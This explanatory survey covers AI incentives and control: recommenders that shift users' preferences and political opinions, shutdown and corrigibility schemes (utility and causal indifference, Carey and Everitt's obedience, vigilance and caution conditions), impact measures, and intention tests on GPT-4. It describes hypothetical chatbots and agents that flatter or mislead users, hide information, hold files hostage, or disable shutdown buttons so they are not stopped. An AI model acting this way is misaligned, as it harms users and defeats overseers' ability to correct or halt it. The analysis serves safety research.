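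They judge the forecast shift against two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the way preferences would develop with random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. They then measure how much users with these baseline preferences would have valued the recommended items. A recommender that scores well only under the new preferences has probably changed people to suit what it shows them.

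The test used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. In the table below, the "short-sighted" recommender maximises immediate engagement, the "long-term" one maximises engagement over time, and the last one's objective also includes value under both baselines.

| Recommender | Value under users' actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
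|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, from users who had come to like things they would originally have disliked. The short-sighted recommender cannot gain from users' later preferences, but it still shifted them in the same direction, by a smaller amount. Users' preferences are therefore a second simulated example of a state that is unstable under behaviour not aimed at changing it.

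The learned model's forecasts were less accurate than its rankings. It estimated the long-term recommender's values under the two baselines as 1.28 and 2.05, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the one whose objective included the baselines. A designer could have used the model to choose between the two, but not to check whether the long-term recommender was harmful.

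Adding baselines to the objective also differs from using a path-specific objective, because it rewards the recommender for keeping preferences near a chosen course and so gives it an incentive to control them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system that actively kept people's preferences from changing would be undesirable, which is partly why they combine several baselines.

In the recommender simulation, the natural shift and the policy baseline both use random recommendations to stand in for having no recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence against this, namely that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random.

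Language models can also simulate users. *SimUSER* (2025) describes 50 simulated film-watchers whose recommender offered them only action and horror. When they rated 500 randomly chosen films, they tended to rate those two genres higher than before, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Simulations like this could reveal instability with little effort, but a simulated viewer who didn't change would be weak evidence that real viewers won't. Even the shift in ratings found here needs checking on other data.

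### Telling a changed taste from a changed record

Real data pose a different problem, because people can change what they do without changing what they want. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon customers' records by dividing each person's history into periods. For electronics and clothing, it compares the mix of categories in adjacent periods using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes and grows as they differ. The average was 0.795. The typical customer also dealt with only new items in every period. The paper concludes that changing preferences are the norm, but somebody who buys a laptop in March and a laptop bag in April would contribute to both figures without any change in taste. Neither figure shows whether recommendations caused the change.

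Consistent behaviour also doesn't show that a recommender had no effect. Someone who watches one recommended horror film and then ten more may have acquired a taste for horror, or may have liked it all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to 1981 work by the economist James Heckman. Economists usually address it with models that account for differences in people's tastes, then estimate how much an earlier choice affects a later one beyond those differences.

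A further complication is that the recommender learns from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that temporarily promotes celebrity-related content. People's reactions to the campaign become new data, which can change what the platform recommends after the campaign ends. If people then watch more celebrity content than before, that could be because the platform offers them more of it.

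Randomly assigning people to feeds separates a feed's effect from the tastes people already have, and asking them about their views avoids inferring those views from clicks. The largest such test of alternative feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as news from varied sources or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

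On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had changed feeds in other ways and found no effect on polarisation.

Four of the five alternatives were meant to reduce polarisation, so the small effect suggests that partisan hostility is hard to change even deliberately. This supports the guess about political preferences, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the rankers did not learn which posts changed each user's feelings, as a manipulative agent might. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed everybody's feed at once, because people would influence one another and creators would adapt their posts.

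Other political opinions appear less stable. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It made them, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may be more malleable than political identity, and that identity might take longer than a few weeks to shift.

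The experiment cannot show whether the changes in opinion increased engagement or were only a side effect of X's algorithm. Either way, a designer who treated "political beliefs" as a single stable state would be wrong, because some of those beliefs are not stable.

Taking the algorithm away had no comparable effect. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held roughly the same opinions as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason: the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. A designer who tests for stability by switching a recommender off for existing users could therefore find no change in their opinions, even if the recommender had shifted those opinions when people first started using it.

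## 2023: shutdown, where more than a missing incentive is needed

A platform can switch off its recommender because the recommender has no way to resist. A more capable agent might talk people out of switching it off, or leave copies of itself running elsewhere. Some designers have therefore tried to build agents that gain nothing from influencing whether they are ordered to stop, but such an agent may still harm the person who gives the orders.

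Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. For an agent with a shutdown button, they want a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
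4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

All five concern the agent's incentives. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt instead list conditions on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. They prove that an agent meeting these conditions doesn't harm the person on average.

### The shutdown game

Their game has five main variables:

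- $D_1$ is what the agent does before it receives an instruction.
- $H$ is the human's instruction, and $H = 0$ is a request to stop.
- $D_2$ is how the agent responds.
- $S$ records whether the agent really stops, along with any other agents it has built. $S = 0$ means that they have all stopped.
- $U$ is the human's utility, where 0 is a neutral level. The agent may be maximising something else.

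A directed path runs through them in that order. $D_2$ and $S$ are separate because an agent may decide to stop after passing its work to programs that keep running.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose half of users gain 1 from a longer conversation and the other half lose 3, while everyone gets 0 if the chatbot stops. Users know which group they are in. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate them and stops on request, users gain 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average.

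### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The theorem has three conditions. An agent with policy $\pi$ is obedient if a request to stop always works, including in situations where the human would not normally make one:

$$P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$$

The human is vigilant if they ask the agent to stop whenever carrying on would be worse for them, given what they can observe, $\mathbf{pa}^H$:

$$H = 0 \;\text{ whenever }\; \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] > 0$$

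The agent must behave so that the human is vigilant with probability 1. A vigilant human may also ask the agent to stop unnecessarily.

Finally, the agent is cautious if stopping it would leave the human no worse off than the neutral level:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable", and prove that it gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The proof divides what the human might observe into two groups of situations:

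- **Carrying on is worse than stopping.** A vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the human gets the utility of stopping.
- **Carrying on is at least as good.** Whether or not the agent stops, the human expects at least the utility of stopping.

The human's overall expected utility is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$, which caution keeps from being negative.

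If any one condition fails, the guarantee can fail too. In the table below, each of the last three chatbots breaks only one condition:

| What the chatbot does | Condition that fails | Users who benefit from it | Users it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone and stops on request | None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opens a new window when a user closes it | Obedience | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Convinces everyone that it is good for them | Vigilance | 1 | −3 | −1 |
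| Arranges for users to lose their files if it stops | Caution | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Users of the second chatbot ask it to stop, but it carries on. The third would stop if asked, but nobody asks. The fourth would also stop, but suppose that a user would then lose the files, which are worth 5 to them. The users it harms lose only 3 if it continues, so even a vigilant user doesn't ask it to stop.

Caution also covers damage that remains after the agent stops. If a trading agent has already lost its owner's savings, stopping it won't bring them back, so $U_{S=0}$ is negative. An agent whose copies keep trading after it stops fails the obedience condition instead.

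The guarantee applies to average outcomes, and whether a human counts as vigilant depends on what they can see. Suppose that half of users gain 3 and half lose 1, and that the chatbot hides the signs that would tell them which group they are in. Each user expects to gain 1 from carrying on, so a vigilant user need not ask it to stop. The chatbot meets all three conditions, but the users who lose would have stopped it if they had known. An agent that meets the conditions can therefore sometimes avoid shutdown by withholding information, provided users still benefit on average, although *Human Control* claims that it cannot.

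The paper acknowledges that the conditions permit other kinds of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop the agent.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Designers had already tried to remove the agent's incentive to influence the instruction. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead.

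One way to do this is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Soares and colleagues proved that if it is too low, the agent will sacrifice some of its task's value to prevent a press of the button, and if it is too high, to cause one. For example, suppose that the task is worth 10 and that somebody will press the button half the time. The agent can manipulate people to lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the task's value by 1.

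| Reward for shutting down | No manipulation | Preventing a press | Provoking a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

Here the agent leaves the button alone if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. As manipulation takes less effort, that range shrinks towards exactly 10, which is what the agent would have earned without a press. Too high a reward is especially dangerous, because the agent might do harm on purpose to make people press the button.

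Utility indifference sets the reward automatically. Let *V* be the task reward that the agent expects if nobody asks it to stop. If somebody does ask, the agent gets a top-up that brings its expected total to *V*. If the chance of a request is *p*, the agent expects

$$(1 - p)V + pV = V$$

The chance of a shutdown request doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance. It chooses its first action as though no request could come. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a separate approach, "ignorance", in which designers build agents that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. According to the review, Armstrong showed that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

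However, *V* averages over only the cases in which nobody asks the agent to stop, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are. Suppose a chatbot's task is worth 10 on a fast connection and 2 on a slow one, and the two are equally common. If requests to stop are unrelated to the connection, *V* is 6. But if the chatbot got users to close it whenever the connection was slow, *V* would be 10, so it does gain from influencing their requests.

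Jessica Taylor's causal indifference avoids this problem. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid do(H = 0)]$$

where $R^N$ is the reward for its normal task and $R^S$ is a reward for shutting down. It plans for one world in which nobody asks it to stop and another in which somebody does, and nothing it does can change the weight on either. In effect, this removes the arrow from $D_1$ to $H$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

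### An agent with no reason to keep the button working

An agent that doesn't care whether anybody presses its shutdown button may not care whether the button works. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires that an agent want to preserve the button, as well as neither prevent nor cause a press, and describes the combined problem as open. Carey's earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), explains that an agent that isn't trying to avoid shutdown might still disable the button because it finds a slightly better use for the button's physical parts or computing resources.

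In the following example, the agent earns an extra 0.01 by reusing the button's wiring, after which it can't shut down. Its shutdown reward is 0 if it stops on request and −100 if it doesn't.

| | Leave the wiring | Reuse the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward if nobody asks it to stop | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown reward if somebody asks | 0 | −100 |
| Top-up under utility indifference | 10 | 110.01 |
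| **Total under utility indifference** | **10** | **10.01** |
| **Total under causal indifference** | **10** | **−89.99** |

With utility indifference, the top-up fully offsets the penalty, however large it is, so the agent reuses the wiring. For the same reason, it may build other agents that ignore requests to stop. Causal indifference does not offset the penalty, so the agent leaves the wiring alone.

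Carey and Everitt proved results about when each method leads to the three conditions. Both results rely on strong assumptions:

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Follows for requests that actually occur, if the agent's first action always leaves it able to obey | Follows for any request, if at least one policy is obedient |
| Vigilance | Has to be assumed | Has to be assumed |
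| Caution | Has to be assumed for every policy | Has to be assumed for the best policies |

Utility indifference also requires that the human might give either instruction, whatever the agent does. The agent obeys because it is penalised for continuing after a shutdown request, rather than because it is indifferent. In the proofs, the penalty is large enough to rule out disobedient policies. For example, if the task is always worth between −10 and 10, and a policy disobeys a request in 1% of cases, a penalty above 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 rules that policy out.

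### Stopping requests by accident

The assumption about vigilance can fail even if the agent has no incentive to control the instruction. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent gets a small bonus for an action that also manipulates people. For the chatbot, the action could be flattery, which earns it slightly higher ratings. Half of users gain 1 from carrying on and half lose 3, as before. Flattery keeps half of the harmed users from noticing the harm, so they don't ask the chatbot to stop.

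Both kinds of indifferent chatbot flatter everyone, however small the bonus. They obey every request, but a quarter of users lose 3 without making one. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, which is worse than switching the chatbot off at the start. (The formulas printed in the paper do not give its stated average of −1/4, but these numbers do.)

The flattery is rewarded through the ratings, and its effect on requests is a side effect. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the users' ability to notice harm is not stable. Causal indifference also gives an agent no reason to tell people what they need to know to make a good decision.

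Causal indifference also makes an agent plan for an unlikely world in which no shutdown request gets through. People in that world may still want to stop the agent, and when they find that the button doesn't work, they might resort to something more drastic. Taylor's *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this solution brittle and unrealistic. The post attributes the problem to the agent ignoring most of what is likely to happen, which gives the agent strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions.

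### Good reasons and good outcomes

A missing incentive rules out one reason for influencing the instruction, while Carey and Everitt's theorem limits the harm to the human whatever the agent's reasons. Neither guarantee implies the other, as these chatbots show:

| | Users do well on average | Users do badly on average |
|---|---|---|
| **No incentive to influence requests** | An indifferent chatbot that earns no bonus for flattery | The indifferent chatbot that flatters users for ratings |
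| **An incentive to influence requests** | A chatbot that warns users about harm because its reward is their utility | A chatbot that talks users out of leaving to prolong conversations |

Suppose the chatbot that warns its users can tell who is being harmed only from their requests to stop, and that users can't recognise the harm without a warning. With warnings, harmed users ask it to stop, and the average utility is 0.5. If the warnings had no effect on requests, nobody would ask, and the average would be −1. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on requests. This incentive is why it keeps users informed, so removing it could make the chatbot less safe.

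Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a person's values to serve them, is meant to create this kind of incentive. But *Human Control* notes that such an agent may ignore instructions if it has the wrong initial beliefs or the person is not fully rational.

Soares and colleagues had a good reason to focus on incentives. If an agent would benefit from deceiving its programmers, a penalty for deception encourages it to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent with no incentive to deceive doesn't look for loopholes, so its designers don't have to predict every trick.

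Conditions on behaviour are easier to test, because a tester doesn't have to see inside the agent or assume that it maximises anything. They also cover accidental harm. But they describe an agent together with a particular person, so an agent that is safe with an attentive engineer may not be safe with a distracted one.

They also show whether the person is really in control. A chatbot could confuse users into asking for the opposite of what they need, then do the opposite of what they ask. Its users would do as well as those of an honest, obedient chatbot, but if they came to care about having their instructions followed, it would fail them every time. Alexander Turner calls an agent "non-obstructive" if it would still serve people after such a change. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is non-obstructive, for all changes that leave the human vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and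 ensures vigilance. This is why obedience has to cover requests that the human would not currently make. The result doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make its own shutdown too harmful for people to choose.

### Using the conditions in practice

The most direct way to satisfy the theorem is to have an agent maximise its reward over only the policies that meet all three conditions. Carey and Everitt propose this algorithm and explain its main weakness, which is that vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions.

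Designers would therefore have to use approximations. To help people stay vigilant, they might have AI advisers debate the agent's plans, or use tools that inspect its internal workings to detect lies. To encourage caution, they might penalise large or irreversible effects. No one has shown that these methods come close enough to meeting the theorem's conditions, which include vigilance with probability 1. An approximation also brings back the toaster problem, since the agent can look for policies that satisfy the approximate conditions but not the real ones.

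Even shutdown is hard to define for some systems. Suddenly switching off an agent that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off an agent that has outsourced its work might achieve nothing. The model also covers only a single yes-or-no instruction, although designers could apply it separately at each step of a longer task. People would then have to supervise the agent constantly, and some might give it harmful instructions.

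*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) gives up on indifference and recommends building agents that want to shut down. If such an agent could reach its own off-button, it would press it instead of using its abilities against people. But if only people could press the button, the agent would have an instrumental control incentive on their decision, and might manipulate or threaten them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues raised this danger in 2015. The 2024 paper argues that it is not so serious, but wanting to shut down doesn't make an agent careful about what it does beforehand.

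## 2024: definitions that cover intended and unintended effects

A test for instrumental control incentives misses side effects, such as the flattering chatbot preventing requests to stop. Carey's 2024 thesis defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, that can cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if it cannot behave optimally without changing that variable, whether or not the change helps it.

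### Measuring change against a baseline

A change has to be a change from something, so the definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$. It also needs a distance function $\delta$, which is zero when two values are the same, and a threshold $c > 0$. Let $X^{\pi}$ be the value X takes under policy $\pi$. There is an impact incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(X^{\pi^*}, X^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c$$

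Both values come from the same setting of the exogenous variables, so the formula compares each user with the same user under the baseline. (The thesis prints "for some assignment ε" beside the expectation, which leaves it unclear whether to average, and the version here does. It also restricts X to variables that the decision cannot affect. That must be a slip, because its own theorem requires the opposite.)

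A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and a utility node are both descendants of the decision. If X is not a descendant, it takes the same value under every policy, so its distance from its baseline value is always zero. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, for which the distance is zero. When both are descendants, Carey builds a model in which X and the utility both equal the decision, which is 0 or 1. The only optimal policy chooses 1, so X differs from its value under a baseline that chooses 0.

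An instrumental control incentive requires one path that runs from the decision through X to the utility. Any diagram with such a path also passes the impact test, but so does a fork, in which one path leads from the decision to X and a separate one to the utility.

The redesigned recommender has a forked diagram, with one path from posts to opinions and another from posts to predicted clicks, so it can have no instrumental control incentive on opinions. Take the version in which calm users give political posts 3.5 clicks, so that the predicted averages are 4.4 for political posts and 4.2 for apolitical ones. The only optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. If the distance is 1 when a user's mood differs from the baseline and 0 when it doesn't, the average distances are:

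| Baseline posts | Average distance | Impact incentive at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical for everyone | 0.5 | Yes |
| Political or apolitical, at random | 0.25 | Yes |
| Political for everyone | 0 | No |

An impact incentive does not imply that the change is bad. With the original 3 clicks, the optimal policy is to show apolitical posts. This leaves half of users calmer than the political baseline does, so the recommender has an impact incentive relative to that baseline.

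Although the impact test admits more diagrams, a particular model can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive. For example, the recommender that chooses between football and music posts earns one click either way, by putting the user in a matching mood. Every available policy is therefore optimal, including whichever one serves as the baseline. If the recommender could also show nothing and earn no clicks, every optimal policy would affect the user's mood relative to a baseline of showing nothing.

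The broader test also depends less on what a designer counts as the agent. Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an example involving Q-learning, a training method in which a system learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system counts as the agent, its action affects the next state of the environment, which affects its reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If only the part that selects the highest estimate counts as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. Both diagrams admit an impact incentive on the next state, but the second admits no instrumental control incentive on it, even though the machine is the same and its effects on that state may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

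### When both incentives are absent

If a diagram admits no impact incentive on X, it admits no instrumental control incentive on X either. As long as the decision can affect the agent's utility, the absence of an impact incentive means the decision cannot affect X. This rules out both side effects and deliberate influence under every policy. But this condition is of little use for protecting opinions from a recommender, because posts influence opinions.

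A designer can get a weaker guarantee from the numbers in one model. If there is only one optimal policy and neither incentive is present for the chosen baseline, distance and threshold, an optimal agent keeps X within the threshold of its baseline on average, and its average utility doesn't depend on its effect on X. With the distance used above and a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of users might still have a different mood. As with the instrumental control incentive alone, a tie between optimal policies would weaken this guarantee, and the agent could still respond to X.

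### Would another policy do if the effect were assured?

Impact incentives leave out motive. Definitions of intention put it back, by asking why an agent preferred its policy to some alternative. The informal test by which Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car builds on a formal one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the notation used so far, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends to affect X, relative to an alternative $\hat\pi$, if X belongs to a set of variables Y for which

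$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the same condition. The right side is what the alternative would earn if the variables in Y took the values they have under $\pi$.

Sets are necessary because an agent can have several reasons for the same action. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would leave the bomb at home only if both deaths were assured, so he intends both. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's nothing, assuring Rufus's death would be enough for him to leave the bomb at home, so Sibella's death would be a side effect.

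Which effects an agent intends can depend on the alternative considered. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist called Daniel can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme has an overhead of 1, so he chooses the first programme, worth 8, over the second, worth 6. If 5 schools were guaranteed whatever he did, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it, so relative to that programme he intends only the schools. Relative to doing nothing, he intends both the schools and the clinics, because he would give up his programme only if both were guaranteed. Doing nothing would then be worth 9, compared with 5 if only the schools were guaranteed and 4 if only the clinics were.

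Carey calls this test additive, because it gives the alternative policy an effect it would otherwise lack. He adds a subtractive test, which takes the effect away from the agent's own policy and checks whether that policy then does no better than the alternative. In both tests, the alternative must have been worse to begin with. The original three-node recommender, which maximises actual clicks, shows how the tests differ:

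| Average clicks | Opinions as after political posts | Opinions as after apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Apolitical posts | 4.7 | 4.2 |

- **Instrumental control incentive:** present, because 4.0 differs from 6.5.
- **Subtractive intention:** present, because 4.0 is below 4.2. Without its effect on opinions, the recommender would do better with apolitical posts.
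- **Additive intention:** absent, because 4.7 is below 6.5. If users were going to be just as agitated anyway, the recommender would still show them political posts, which agitated people click more.

So by the additive test, the recommender doesn't intend to change opinions, even though it wouldn't show political posts if they had no effect on opinions. The result also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we added a node for how much attention the posts attract, and their direct effect on clicks went through it. Fixing attention and opinion together would then make apolitical posts worth 6.5, while fixing either alone would not, so the recommender would intend to affect both.

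### An actual policy and every optimal policy

Whether an agent intends an effect depends on the policy it actually follows, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on all the optimal policies. Either can therefore be present without the other.

The recommender that could either match users' tastes or make them crave addictive content had no instrumental control incentive on craving, because matching their tastes was equally good. If it chooses addictive content, however, it intends the craving relative to the alternative of showing everyone comedy, which only half of users would watch. This is because comedy would do just as well as addictive content if users had the craving anyway.

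The lecturer who went online for undergraduates, although it cut their attendance, is the opposite case. That lecturer had an instrumental control incentive on attendance but didn't intend the fall by either test. If attendance were going to fall anyway, a lecture in the room would average only 60, against 80 online, and if attendance didn't fall, going online would do even better.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend this death.

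Ward and colleagues refined Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose that some viewers fall asleep with a video app running. This gives the app's recommender its highest reward, although its choices have no effect on who falls asleep. The earlier definition requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the policy, which implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Under the refined definition, an agent can intend an outcome only in circumstances where, according to its own model, its decision is a cause of that outcome. The recommender therefore intends awake viewers to watch, but not sleeping ones.

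### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy, to two kinds of system. For the first, they reinterpreted other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running right even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

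They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed some outcome:

| Situation | Added to the prompt | Change in the reply | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about taking aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of advising against self-treatment | GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help |
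| GPT-4 has to make a user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | GPT-4 intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | GPT-4 did not intend "apple" |
| A user wants French instructions for making an explosive translated | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses to translate | GPT-4 intended to teach the user |

In another exchange, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", which is consistent with "monkey" being an instrumental goal.

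The paper demonstrates each case with a single exchange and reports no repetitions or success rates, although a language model's reply can change with small differences in wording. The last row also shows that a sentence in a prompt may do more than guarantee an outcome. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Under the first explanation, GPT-4 would not have intended to teach anyone to make explosives, but under the second it may have.

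### Penalising effects whatever their reason

Designers who want to prevent side effects can add an impact measure to the agent's objective. This is a penalty for changing the environment, whatever the agent's reason. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual form as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

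where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time *t*, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the designers' original reward, $b_t$ is a baseline state, *d* measures the distance between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, a recommender could lose $\lambda$ for each user whose mood differs from what it would have been after apolitical posts. The redesigned recommender's political posts would then score 4.4 − 0.5$\lambda$ against 4.2 for apolitical ones, so any $\lambda$ above 0.4 would stop it from agitating people. The original recommender gains much more from agitation. Its political posts would score 6.5 − 0.5$\lambda$ against 4.2, so $\lambda$ would have to be above 4.6. A designer who doesn't know how much a side effect raises the agent's score therefore can't tell how large the penalty must be. Starting with a high penalty and lowering it until the agent does something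 useful may not work either, because Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

Doing nothing is the most common baseline, but it isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. There are also two ways to compare an agent's behaviour with inaction, and each can go wrong:

- **Inaction since the start.** An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward the agent may put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.
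- **Inaction at the latest step.** This removes the reason to put the vase back, but also the reason to undo damage. An agent leaving for the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door again. The penalty applies when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel it.

In a chaotic environment, almost any action has large effects. An agent that predicts well might foresee that walking across a room will eventually change the weather. If the penalty treats this like any other change, the agent may do nothing, and a penalty low enough to let it move may also let it cause serious damage.

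The distance measure raises a further difficulty, because some changes are harmless or even welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Designers could weight the changes by how bad they are, but the impact measure was supposed to spare them from listing everything that matters.

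### A penalty or indifference

A path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on opinions, while an impact measure creates one, as Carroll and colleagues' baselines did, by making the agent's utility depend on opinions. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Path-specific objective | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Removed | Created by the penalty |
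| Popular posts that also change opinions | Shown | Shown only if they are worth the penalty |
| Changes in opinion from other causes | Ignored | Resisted if they move opinions away from the baseline |
| What designers have to choose | A default course for opinions | A baseline, a distance and the size of the penalty |

Carey recommends the path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation, since it leaves people free to discover new interests. An impact measure is better when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from that. For example, they may want a recommender to suppress extremist creators' posts to protect users, which an indifferent recommender would have no reason to do.

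Both methods normally require an estimate of how each person would have turned out under a different policy. An impact measure can avoid this by comparing populations, because designers can measure the proportion of agitated users under each policy. But this comparison can miss large effects on individuals. If one feed agitated only the young and another only the old, and the two groups were the same size, half of users would be agitated under either feed. Switching feeds would change every user's mood, but the measured impact would be zero.

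### Harm without an incentive or an intention

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count only changes that leave a person worse off than a default action would have. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar a$ the default action, and $V$ the affected person's utility, which may have nothing to do with the agent's own. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; V_{\bar a} - V_a\right)\right]$$

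The expected benefit is the same expression with $V_a$ and $V_{\bar a}$ swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the difference between the person's expected utility under the action and under the default.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
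|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that maximises the recovery rate has no preference between the treatments, although one of them kills people who would have lived. A trial that recorded only recoveries and deaths could not distinguish them either. An agent that also subtracts any positive multiple of the expected harm from its utility will prefer Treatment 1.

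This measure differs from both an impact measure and an aversion to risk. In another example from the paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up by as much as 20 times, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. With leaving the investment alone as the default, the expected harms, calculated here, are:

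| Action | Average return | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the investment by 20 | $2,000 | $158 |
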